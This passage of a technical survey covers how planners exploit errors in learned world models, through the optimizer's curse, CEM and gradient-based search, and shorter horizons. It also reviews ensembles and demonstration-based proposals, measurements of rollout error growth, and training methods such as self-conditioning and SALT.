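| Worthless candidates | Their best score, on average | Chance of picking the good plan | Average true value of the choice |
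|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | practically 0 | 0.0 |

A large enough search will choose a worthless plan over the good one, even when the good plan is always among the candidates and scored correctly. The highest score among the worthless plans grows slowly with the number of candidates $N$. It is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for scoring errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, though this formula somewhat overestimates it. With $\sigma = 1$, ten thousand candidates would raise the highest score to only 3.9. Doubling $\sigma$ would double it.

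Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler introduced the name in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), a study of people choosing between options by their estimated value. In their 2007 correction to the paper, the expected disappointment still shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that the problem can arise even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

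More search can also improve the choice. Every plan added in the table is worthless, but a real search also finds better ones. If true values and model errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the plan chosen from 10 candidates has an average predicted value of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3. Half of the predicted value is error in both cases, but the larger search still finds a better plan on average. More search does harm when the candidates differ little in true value, or when the good plans are already in the pool and further sampling mostly adds errors.

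### Errors that the candidates share

The example also assumes independent errors. If the model overrates every candidate by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, however large the error is. Most real cases lie in between. If three quarters of the error variance in the example is common to all candidates, including the good plan, the part that differs between the worthless plans has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The planner then picks the good plan 97% of the time, even among 1,000 others.

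Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, executed every candidate plan in the simulator and compared its true cost with the predicted cost. For the models they started from, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the cost error came from error shared by all candidates from the same starting state, which cannot affect the choice between them. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for predicted states, where the shared part dominated the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

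But the same error in every predicted *state* can change the candidates' *scores* by different amounts. Lu and colleagues point out that if every prediction is off by the same vector, the planner in effect aims at a goal displaced by that vector. This hardly matters while all the candidates end far from the goal, but it can determine which one the planner picks once they end close to it. This happens with the cart from the first section. Its model makes the same error on plans A and B, so the planner in effect aims for 2.25 metres and −0.36 m/s, which is exactly where plan A ends.

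Errors can also be correlated along a single plan, which is more harmful. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares learned models with exact models with added random noise. The noise averaged out over the many endpoints of the search, but the learned models' errors did not, because they were correlated from one imagined step to the next, and the agent could end up going in cycles.

### Exploitation in trained planners

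Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, looked for the selection effect in planners that use CEM. They wrote the planner's cost for a plan $a$ as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the same latent distance to the goal, computed from the state that the simulator actually reaches, and $\epsilon$ is the contribution of prediction error. On 112 short Meta-World tasks with DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed 68 times. In all 68 cases its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The demonstrated solution, whose real cost is zero, had a typical predicted cost of 0.58, against 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. The cost function itself was sound. Applied to real outcomes, it ranked a random success ahead of a random failure 94% of the time. Applied to predicted outcomes, it managed 54%, barely better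 than a coin toss.

They then made the search four times larger. On Meta-World this lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved with DINO-WM went from 45 to 43. On PushT it rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. PushT differs because the model is accurate enough there that the main problem is finding a good plan. In 29 of the 34 failures with the smaller search, the demonstrated solution had a lower predicted cost than anything CEM had tried. A second model, JEPA-WM, fits this pattern less well. Its successes on Meta-World rose from 27 to 34 with the larger search, though a difference of that size could be chance.

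A larger CEM run also samples different plans, so Jia and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which the model chose from random subsets of a fixed set of 30 demonstrated action sequences. Larger subsets raised success from 47% to 63% on the Meta-World tasks where the model ranked the sequences most accurately, but lowered success from 42% to 32% on the tasks where it ranked them least accurately.

They also deliberately degraded the model by storing DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision, without changing PushT or the planner. At full precision, the model scored some failing plan at least as well as the known solution in 22% of the failures on a development set. That share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. This is good evidence that the type of failure depends on the model's accuracy, not only on the task.

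### Search outside the training data

So far every candidate has had errors of the same size. In practice a model is more accurate for some plans than for others, which strengthens the selection effect. Suppose ten of 100 worthless plans are of an unfamiliar kind, for which the standard deviation of the error is 3 instead of 1. The best score among those ten averages 4.6, while the best among the other ninety averages about 2.5. The planner will therefore usually pick one of the ten plans for which the model is least accurate.

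Search produces many such plans. The recorded actions come from people or trained policies, which move smoothly and coordinate their joints, whereas standard CEM starts from independent noise on every action coordinate at every step. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in recordings of a simulated robot arm, 13 directions account for 98% of the variation in chunks of ten actions with six coordinates each, which are vectors of 60 numbers. Noise that is equally strong in every direction puts 78% of its variance into the other 47 directions, which hold only 2% of the recordings' variation.

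An unusual action leads to an unusual state, and the model has to make its next prediction from there, so the mismatch between training and rollout gets worse along the plan. If CEM's elites are plans the model overrated, the next round samples more plans like them.

Jia and colleagues started CEM from retrieved demonstrations instead of pure noise and otherwise left it unchanged. On the 112 Meta-World tasks, the two searches reached similar predicted costs with DINO-WM, but the one that started from demonstrations solved 88 tasks and the ordinary one solved 45. A low predicted cost was a much more reliable sign of success in the region that the demonstrations covered.

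### Gradient descent and adversarial plans

Sampling finds overrated plans by chance, while gradient descent can move directly toward them. Gradient descent computes how the predicted cost changes with each number in the action sequence, then adjusts all the numbers at once to lower it. The predicted cost is the real cost plus an error, so a step can lower it by reducing either one.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Shifting every pixel in the worst direction can change a classifier's answer, even when the shifts are too small for a person to notice. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. The effect grows with the number of inputs. A plan of 25 steps with two action coordinates per step has 50 inputs. If the score is equally sensitive to each, shifting every input slightly in the direction that improves the score changes it about seven times as much as shifting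 them by the same amount in random directions.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this effect as the distance to the goal after executing the plan in the simulator, minus the distance the model predicted. On 50 PointMaze navigation problems, this model-simulator gap grew as gradient descent went on, because the predicted distance kept falling while the real distance did not. CEM showed almost no gap on the same problems, but the Meta-World results above show that it is not immune in general.

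They considered two explanations. Gradient descent may lead to states that are missing from the training data, or the predicted cost may be so jagged as a function of the actions that descent gets stuck in spurious minima. To address the first, they ran the gradient planner, executed its plans in the simulator and trained the model on the results. To address the second, they used adversarial training. At each training step, they perturbed the recorded latent states and actions, within set limits, in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original next state. This makes the predictions change more smoothly with the actions and doesn't require a simulator. All the planners in the table replan as they go.

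| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After training on its own corrected plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall (navigation through a door) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator, and let gradient descent match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. Adding the planner's own trajectories to the training data had no effect on two of the three tasks and did not reduce the gap. This is evidence that missing data alone does not explain exploitation, at least for gradient planners.

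### A less accurate model calls for a shorter horizon

A planner can exploit the model's errors more when it considers more candidates or looks further ahead. People had long shortened the planning horizon to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model is learned from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own can give a better policy, even with unlimited computation.

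Jiang and colleagues treat planning as a form of overfitting. In supervised learning, choosing the best of very many hypotheses on a small dataset will probably yield one that fits the noise. In planning, the hypotheses are policies, and the planner picks the one that does best in a model estimated from a small dataset. Restricting the set of hypotheses limits overfitting, and Jiang and colleagues proved that lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ restricts the set of policies that could be optimal when the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can take any values. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so barring ties there is one such policy. The set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises, and near $\gamma = 1$ it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least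 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later found that the set seems to grow gradually, which makes $\gamma$ a practical way to control its size.

The planner uses $\gamma$, but the task judges the policy by a larger discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. With $n$ observations of each action in each state, the value lost compared with the best policy is at most

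$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

with probability at least $1-p$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of trusting the estimated model. It rises with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. As a numerical guarantee the bound is nearly useless: for $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term alone is 90 when the highest possible value is 100. Its use is in showing that the two terms pull in opposite directions, and that more data moves the balance towards longer horizons.

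The experiments support this. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories, and planned with a range of discount factors. Performance was typically best at an intermediate value. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ at 0.99, the best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and rose with the amount of data. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which tests each policy in a model built from held-out data, came close to the best fixed value at every sample size.

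These are small problems with tabulated probabilities, and the models are inaccurate because they are estimated from too few samples. A neural network can also be systematically wrong, and more data of the same kind may not correct it. The planners also ignore everything beyond their horizon, whereas many current systems add a terminal value function, which can itself overestimate.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related limit without assuming anything about where the errors come from. It calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment. On any reasonably rich set of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies as the true model does or rates them all the same. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will come across such a pair,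 or that the difference will matter.

So the paper also asks when a model can never reverse a pair by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ in both rankings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability in the wrong place at each step, this is guaranteed up to an effective horizon of

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

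With a margin of one reward unit and 1% of probability misplaced, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about nine times as long, requires cutting the misplaced probability a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma and, like the lemma, describes the worst case.

A plan's quality depends on how thoroughly the planner optimises as well as how far it looks ahead. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy after one step of improvement in the model with the policy that is fully optimal in the model. If the model ranks the two in the wrong order, the one-step policy does at least as well in reality. This is true almost by definition, but it means that a planner with a bad enough model can do better by stopping early. A model's accuracy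 can also vary between states, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how much model error accumulates around each state and sets the planning horizon there to match.

### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse shrinks each estimate towards its prior expectation, and shrinks less reliable estimates more. Suppose that plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If one plan's score is 3 and its error has a standard deviation of 2, the score shrinks to 0.6. If another plan's score is 2 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the score shrinks to 1.6, so the second plan now ranks higher. If all the errors were equally large, every score would shrink by the same factor, and the planner would overestimate its chosen plan less but still choose the same one.

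To use this, a planner needs to know which of its predictions are unreliable. The usual method is to train several models from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Lu and colleagues built this into CEM with three versions of a world model. Each version scores all the candidates, and the planner standardises its costs to $s_m(k)$ for version $m$ and candidate $k$, so that no version dominates through its scale. It then ranks the candidates by

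$$\operatorname{mean}_m s_m(k) + \beta\,\operatorname{std}_m s_m(k)$$

where lower is better. The mean cancels some of the errors peculiar to one version, and the second term penalises candidates on which the versions disagree. With LeWM on PushT and $\beta = 1$, success rose from 89.6% for a single model to 92.0%. Giving the single model three times as many samples, at the same computing cost, yielded 89.3%.

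The gain was small, averaging half a percentage point over nine comparisons planned in advance on several tasks, six of which showed an improvement. The evidence for the penalty itself is also mixed. It helped on PushT, where the ensemble reached 90.8% without it, but plain averaging was usually better for choosing from fixed sets of candidates.

An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share. When all the members are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the disagreement penalty is zero. Here, the members shared most of their errors. Among models trained with the same recipe, the correlation between errors on the best candidates was never below 0.72. Combining models trained with different recipes lowered the correlation and gave somewhat larger gains.

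Other methods act on uncertainty more drastically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes how MOReL, a method from 2020, replaces highly uncertain transitions in the model with a dead end, so that no plan gains by passing through them. *Second Thoughts* (2026) accepts a searched plan only after comparing it with repeated imagined rollouts of the agent's existing policy. Repeating the rollouts shows how much the predictions vary but cannot reveal a bias they all share.

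### Proposals drawn from observed behaviour

The other family of remedies keeps the search close to actions the model has seen. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to restore corrupted data, using the same trajectories as the forward model. Such a network changes unfamiliar inputs much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change indicates how unusual a plan is. Adding this measure to the objective improved planning with both gradient-based and sampling methods.

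Crosby and colleagues changed the sampling itself. In *Back on Track*, a trained policy controls a robot arm, and a planner takes over briefly when a learned monitor detects a loss of progress. The planner asks the policy for its next chunk of actions and searches around it with CEM. To choose the perturbations, it uses the 13 directions described above, in proportion to how much the recorded actions vary along each. Candidates therefore differ from the policy's action in ways that real action sequences differ from one another. (MuZero's learned policy steers its tree search towards likely moves in a similar spirit.)

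On four simulated tasks with 300 trials each, this method succeeded in 80.9% of trials. When Crosby and colleagues replaced the learned directions with generic smooth noise, success fell to 76.2%. The 4.7-point difference is the best available estimate of the proposal's contribution, but it could come from less exploitation, more efficient search, or both. The whole system, including the monitor, raised success from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real arm. Crosby and colleagues say the proposal reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model sometimes predicted grasps that did not happen, the robot knocked the bottle over, and the system did slightly worse than the policy alone.

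Leaving the model out of the choice entirely can solve more tasks than planning with it. For 168 further Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 demonstrated action sequences whose start and end best matched the robot's current and desired hand positions. Executing their plain average solved 127 tasks. Using the world model to pick the best of the 30 solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, and starting CEM from the 30 solved 92 and 89. Much of the advantage came from knowing the desired hand position, and when retrieval didn't use it, the average solved only 13. Averaging is also poorly suited to tasks that need a precise path. On PushT it solved 44 of 96 episodes, against 80 for DINO-WM with CEM started from demonstrations. On Wall, where the agent has to go through a door, it solved 3 of 64 against 59, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times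 and their average hits the wall.

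## Measured error growth in trained models, and training that slows it

The bounds on rollout error allow anything from a low plateau to exponential growth, and nobody can measure the constants in those bounds exactly for a trained network. Researchers therefore measure error growth directly by running trained models open-loop on recorded actions.

### What makes errors grow faster

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, made an early systematic study of this kind, varying the system, the data and the network separately. Their main test system has three state variables:

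$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$$

All the eigenvalues of $A$ equal a chosen number $\rho$. A disturbance eventually dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. Small networks were trained on 100 trajectories and tested on 100 others, with every state variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the squared error was computed.

For clearly stable systems, the error did not compound. It fell over the first few steps and then stayed level, with nearly the same curve for every $\rho$ below 0.25. As $\rho$ approached 1 the predictions deteriorated quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. Other changes had less effect on the growth:

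| What changed | Effect on rollout error |
|---|---|
| More random noise in the dynamics | Higher error, but no faster divergence |
| 3 to 81 state variables, with the size of $A$ held down | Somewhat higher error, but no faster growth |
| 3 to 81 state variables, with $A$ left to grow | Much faster growth |
| Network size, from one layer of 32 units to three of 512 | Little |
| More than 10 training trajectories | Little |
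| Each joint angle given as a sine and a cosine (five-joint arm) | Lower error early on and at the plateau |
| Actions recomputed from the predicted states (simulated robots) | About ten times higher error |

The last row matters for planners such as TD-MPC2, which take some of their candidates from a learned policy. The policy chooses each action based on a predicted state, so an error in that state also changes the next action.

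The small effects of network size and training data were measured on the linear system, which was an unusual test because every trajectory had its own random $A$ and $B$. No single network could therefore learn what an action would do. Setting $B$ to zero cut the error about a hundredfold. A model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network, which suggests that a better network would not have reduced the error much. On the simulated robots (a pole on a cart, a quadrotor and the five-joint arm), the type of model mattered, but the best type differed between robots.

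A plateau in the error is often not a sign of accurate predictions. States in a stable system stay within a limited region, so even a prediction unrelated to the true state can only be so far from it. Lambert and colleagues found that the error usually levelled off after the predictions had become useless for control. They found the same limit in the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos. Small differences there grow exponentially at first, but the prediction error stayed bounded because the trajectories never leave a bounded region.

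Predictions were more accurate for a 27-gram quadrotor flown at the lower of two control frequencies. At that frequency, each time step is longer, so the quadrotor turns further between readings and sensor noise hides less of the change. A one-second forecast also needs fewer model calls.

### States that the real system cannot produce

Squared error doesn't show what a bad prediction looks like. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example in which the predicted states stop making sense. In Shooter, a small video game, a ship fires bullets at three targets, each with a white bullseye moving back and forth across it. The model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-7-pixel patch of the previous frame. It can predict everything perfectly except the bullseyes, because one frame doesn't show which way they are moving.

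This flaw matters even though the agent can score without hitting a bullseye. In a rollout, the model draws some bullseye pixels in the wrong places, producing an image that the game could never display. Because the training data contains no such images, the next prediction has more errors, and these spread to the targets. After a few steps the targets have mostly disappeared, so the planner has no reason to shoot. This happens even with the model that has the lowest possible one-step error for its type.

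Talvitie also shows a rollout from another model of the same type. This model makes exactly the same errors as the first when it starts from a real frame, so a one-step test on real frames cannot distinguish the two. Given a corrupted frame, however, the second model predicts a sensible one, and the targets remain in the rollout.

### Growth curves of current latent models

Latent models have fewer ways to produce an impossible picture, but they also take their own imperfect predictions as input. In *CARE-WM*, Lin and Zhao (2026) measured how error grows in LeWM and in CARE-WM, their retrained version of it, on 64 recorded trajectories per task. Each prediction covers five environment steps. The table gives the mean squared latent error in thousandths. The first and last columns show the error for the same target, predicted from real frames in the first and from predicted frames in the last.

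| Model and task | From real frames | 2nd prediction | 3rd prediction | 6th prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| LeWM, PushT | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 37.3 |
| CARE-WM, TwoRoom | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| CARE-WM, PushT | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Squaring exaggerates growth, so the growth factors here use the square root of the squared error. Between the third and sixth predictions, LeWM's error in TwoRoom grows by a factor of 1.4, the same factor that independent, partly cancelling errors would give when their number doubles. In PushT the error grows by a factor of 2.9, faster than linear growth, which would give 2. PushT involves contact, which can turn a small error in position into a large one in the block's orientation. The squared error of the sixth PushT prediction is still only about 4% of the variance of the latent states, so the error is far from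 a plateau at the horizon LeWM's planner uses.

The fast growth on PushT does not seem to last. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, trained their own copy of LeWM and measured its error over 20 predictions. The last error was 12.8 times the first. Linear growth would have made it 20 times the first, and growth at the rate implied by the factor of 2.9 more than 800 times. The two measurements come from separately trained models, so they may not be exactly comparable, but sustained exponential growth is hard to reconcile with either the 20-step figure or the TwoRoom results.

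Over hundreds of steps, the error levels off. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, trained latent models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. They measured the distance between the predicted and true latent states, divided by the average distance between two unrelated states. For their standard model, this ratio was 0.39 after 39 steps and close to 1 after 200, when the prediction was about as far from the true state as a randomly chosen state would be.

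Chaos explains little of the early error. In this system it multiplies a small error by $e \approx 2.7$ about every 233 steps on average, so the error would grow by only 18% over 39 steps. Most of the remaining error must come from the model, so better training could in principle remove that part.

### Training on the model's own predictions

The direct remedy for the training-rollout mismatch is to put predicted states into the training data. Talvitie introduced a method of this kind in 2014 under the name Hallucinated Replay, and Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell used a similar one for time-series prediction in 2015. In outline:

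1. Train a one-step model on recorded transitions.
2. Start it from a recorded state and roll it out under the recorded actions, which gives predicted states $\hat s_1, \hat s_2, \dots$
3. For each step $k$, make a new training example with the *predicted* state $\hat s_k$ and the action $a_k$ as input, and the *recorded* state $s_{k+1}$ as the target.
4. Train the model on these examples.
5. Roll out the new model and repeat, because its predictions have changed.

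This takes little extra computation, since it only adds ordinary model calls and supervised learning, but the training targets are not quite right. In the cart example from the first section, the model predicts a position of 2 metres and a velocity of 2 m/s after the first push, while the real cart is at 1.90 metres and moving at 1.90 m/s. For the next push of −1, step 3 pairs the predicted state with the recorded outcome, which is 2.61 metres and 0.71 m/s. But a real cart that started at 2 metres and 2 m/s would end up at 2.80 metres and 0.80 m/s. The example therefore trains the model to return to the recorded path, even where the true dynamics would not.

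For small errors this is the self-correction that Talvitie wants, but for large ones it can make the model worse. If the targets have vanished from a predicted Shooter frame but are present in the recorded next frame, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere. Its rollouts then get worse, and so do the training examples made from them. Talvitie observed this feedback loop in a version of the game with fixed bullseyes, which the model could in principle learn perfectly. The agent played better with shorter training rollouts. Performance rose while the rollouts were short and collapsed as they lengthened towards 15 steps.

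Talvitie addressed this by training a separate model for each step of the rollout, so that changing a model could not corrupt its own inputs, and by gradually lengthening the rollouts. This turned a useless planner into a good one when the bullseyes moved, but standard training did better when they were fixed, because the later models still had to learn from noisy inputs.

Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose the environment flips a coin once and never flips it again. The recorded coin shows heads, while a perfect model, sampling its own flip, gets tails. The model is then trained to predict that tails will turn into heads. Talvitie uses this case to prove that even a perfect model can have a non-zero error on its own samples, and limits the method's guarantees to deterministic environments.

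### Gradients through the rollout

The early methods treat predicted inputs as fixed data. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, object that this is closer to data augmentation than to minimising the multi-step error, since the predicted inputs themselves depend on the model's parameters. A multi-step rollout loss takes that dependence into account:

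$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \|\hat z_k - z_k\|^2, \qquad \hat z_k = f(\hat z_{k-1}, a_{k-1}), \quad \hat z_0 = z_0$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each step counts. Backpropagation now runs through the whole chain, so the error at step 5 also changes how the model makes its first four predictions.

Training on multi-step predictions is harder than training on one-step predictions. The computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. The gradient that reaches the first prediction from the fifth contains a product of four matrices, one for each step between them. These matrices also stretch or shrink errors in a rollout. If they stretch strongly, the gradient can explode, and if they shrink strongly, it vanishes. The loss can also gain false solutions. In an example from Benechehab and colleagues, the true system multiplies its state by 0.78 at each step and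 the model multiplies by $\theta$. The two-step prediction depends on $\theta^2$, so a model with $\theta = -0.78$ has no two-step error, although every one-step prediction has the wrong sign.

Benechehab and colleagues trained models with losses over 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps on eight datasets from three simulated control tasks. On most datasets with noisy observations, these losses significantly improved accuracy averaged over 50 prediction steps. They tested control only on swinging up a pole on a cart. Without noise, the 2-step and 4-step losses gave marginally higher returns than one-step training. The 10-step loss did not, although it improved prediction. With 1% noise, none of the losses helped, even when the researchers chose the weights to maximise return.

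Lin and Zhao found a less computationally demanding way to train on predicted states, which they call same-horizon self-conditioning. LeWM's training windows contain four frames, and its predictor can process several positions at once. A first call predicts frames 2, 3 and 4 from real frames. A second call predicts frames 3 and 4 from the predicted frames 2 and 3. The loss covers both calls, and the gradient of the second call flows back through its inputs into the first. The method doesn't need a longer window, and it increases the time per training update by 14% without increasing memory use. A version with three recursive calls over seven frames, which Lin and Zhao trained for comparison, increased the time per update by 93% and memory use by 74%.

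CARE-WM uses self-conditioning and also adjusts, during training, the strength of LeWM's penalty against representation collapse. The errors below are for the sixth prediction, again in thousandths, and each success rate comes from 300 episodes.

| Training | PushT error | PushT success | TwoRoom error | TwoRoom success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 37.3 | 83.7% | 8.6 | 83.7% |
| Three recursive calls | 30.9 | 90.7% | 4.3 | 89.3% |
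| Self-conditioning, gradient blocked | 31.8 | 52.7% | 11.1 | 85.7% |
| Self-conditioning | 25.1 | 92.3% | 4.3 | 88.0% |
| CARE-WM | 7.2 | 97.0% | 4.4 | 96.3% |

Self-conditioning lowered the error and raised success on both tasks about as much as the longer rollouts did. On OGBench-Cube and on Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to reach a target, it raised success by less than two points, which is within the noise.

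The adjustable penalty contributed at least as much. On PushT, adding it to self-conditioning reduced the error from 25.1 to 7.2. Part of that reduction is due to scale, because CARE-WM's latent states are less spread out. Relative to the variance of the latent states, CARE-WM's error is 73% below LeWM's, compared with 81% before adjusting for variance. In TwoRoom the penalty left the error unchanged, but success rose by eight points. Lin and Zhao found that latent distance there agreed better with the real walking distance to the goal, so the penalty also improved the score the planner uses.

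The model in the third row of the table still trains on its own predictions, but the gradient stops at the predicted inputs, as in the methods of 2014 and 2015. On PushT, this model had a lower rollout error than LeWM but solved far fewer tasks. Lin and Zhao found that between epochs 10 and 50 of training, its one-step error fell by 42% while its mean five-step error rose by 81%. The five-step error fell in 21 of the 32 rollouts, each from a different training episode, so the typical rollout did not get worse, but three very bad ones accounted for two thirds of the total error. A planner that searches for overrated plans may well find such cases, which could explain why the model solved fewer tasks, though Lin and Zhao did not test this.

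### Limiting how errors spread

Rollout training does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues trained LeWM with a five-step rollout loss, its average success over four tasks fell from 82.7% to 77.8%. Lin and Zhao trained it with three recursive calls, and its success rose on both tasks they tried. No experiment isolates the cause of these opposite results, and the two set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Lin and Zhao kept LeWM's original loss on real frames and trained for 50 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 10.

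Zhang and colleagues changed the form of the forward model instead. Their model, SALT, is affine in the latent state, which means that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector:

$$f(z, a) = A(a)\,z + b(a)$$

The action determines both the matrix and the vector. If a predicted state is off by $\delta$, the next prediction is off by an extra $A(a)\,\delta$, wherever the state happens to be. The error after $k$ steps is then

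$$\delta_k = A(a_{k-1})\,\delta_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the one-step error made from the true state. In an ordinary network the amplification also depends on the state, so it can change as the rollout drifts. Zhang and colleagues show that among differentiable models, only affine ones avoid this.

The equation can also be used to check how pessimistic a Lipschitz bound is. On PushT, the first matrix stretches some direction by a factor of 2.63. A bound that assumed this factor at every step would allow an initial error to grow by a factor of about 250 million in 20 steps. Multiplying the actual matrices shows that the error grows by a factor of at most 11, because the direction that one matrix stretches most is generally not the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

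SALT is much simpler than LeWM. Its predictor has 0.7 million parameters, compared with 11.6 million for LeWM, and its one-step error is 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. On PushT, SALT's rollout error starts higher than LeWM's but is lower from the fifth step onward. SALT's error grows by a factor of 6.3 over 20 steps, compared with 12.8 for LeWM. The success rates below come from 150 episodes per task.

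| Task | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| PushT | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3% | 94.0% |

The gains do not line up with the error curves. SALT halved the error growth on PushT and gained almost nothing there. On OGBench-Cube, the two models' rollout errors were close over much of the horizon, yet SALT gained 27 points. (A random policy already solves 42% of those episodes, so the scale is shorter than it looks.)

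The failures on the cube task are a better clue. Zhang and colleagues compared each plan's predicted cost with the cost the model computed from the observed result. In 35 of 150 episodes, LeWM failed and the cost rose more than fivefold, compared with 3 episodes for SALT. These plans looked good only in the model, as in the model exploitation described earlier. Error curves measured on recorded actions may not show this problem, because the planner chooses other actions.

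With one-step training, the affine form alone did little better than LeWM, with SALT averaging 84.4%. Rollout training raised SALT's average to 92.7% but slowed its training from 6.0 to 2.4 updates per second.

### Decoding predicted states

Models with a decoder have a second mismatch. The decoder learns to redraw observations from latent states that are at most one prediction away from real data, but in a long forecast it receives states that have drifted much further. Hafner and colleagues considered training PlaNet's decoder on whole rollouts and judged it too expensive for images. Shah and Shrestha tested the idea on the much smaller wave system, under the name rollout-decoded reconstruction. Their standard model already trains its latent states on rollouts of 128 steps. The new loss decodes every one of those predicted states and compares the result with the true wave:

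$$L_{\text{RDR}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\mathrm{dec}(\hat z_k) - o_k\|^2$$

The new loss adds no parameters and lengthens training by 5–10%. With it, the forecast error took 70 steps instead of 39 to reach half the natural variation of the waves, and all 30 paired training runs improved. The latent states drifted somewhat less, and the decoder made smaller errors even when the latent states were equally far from the truth. The experiments do not show how much each change contributed. A model that predicted the waves directly, without a latent state, also took 70 steps to reach that error, so the new loss made up for a problem that the latent state had introduced.

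The new loss sped up learning but hardly improved the final planner. Shah and Shrestha tested it on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, using CEM with an ensemble of ten models. With a quarter of the training data and a fixed number of passes through it, the new loss improved the average pendulum return from −1,263 to −191, but less data also meant fewer training updates. When both versions received the same number of updates as with the full data, the returns were −177 and −165, and the standard model did slightly better on the cart task.

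They also gave the same planner the exact dynamics:

| Task | Standard models | With rollout decoding | Exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −178.1 | −177.5 | −183.7 |
| Cart and pole | 157.3 | 158.6 | 151.0 |

Higher returns are better, so both sets of learned models did at least as well as perfect prediction. On these two simple tasks, with 128 candidate plans per step, model error did not limit the planner, so better prediction could not have improved control. The comparison covers only 20 episodes per task, too few to conclude that the learned models are better than the exact ones.

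### Predicting a distant state directly

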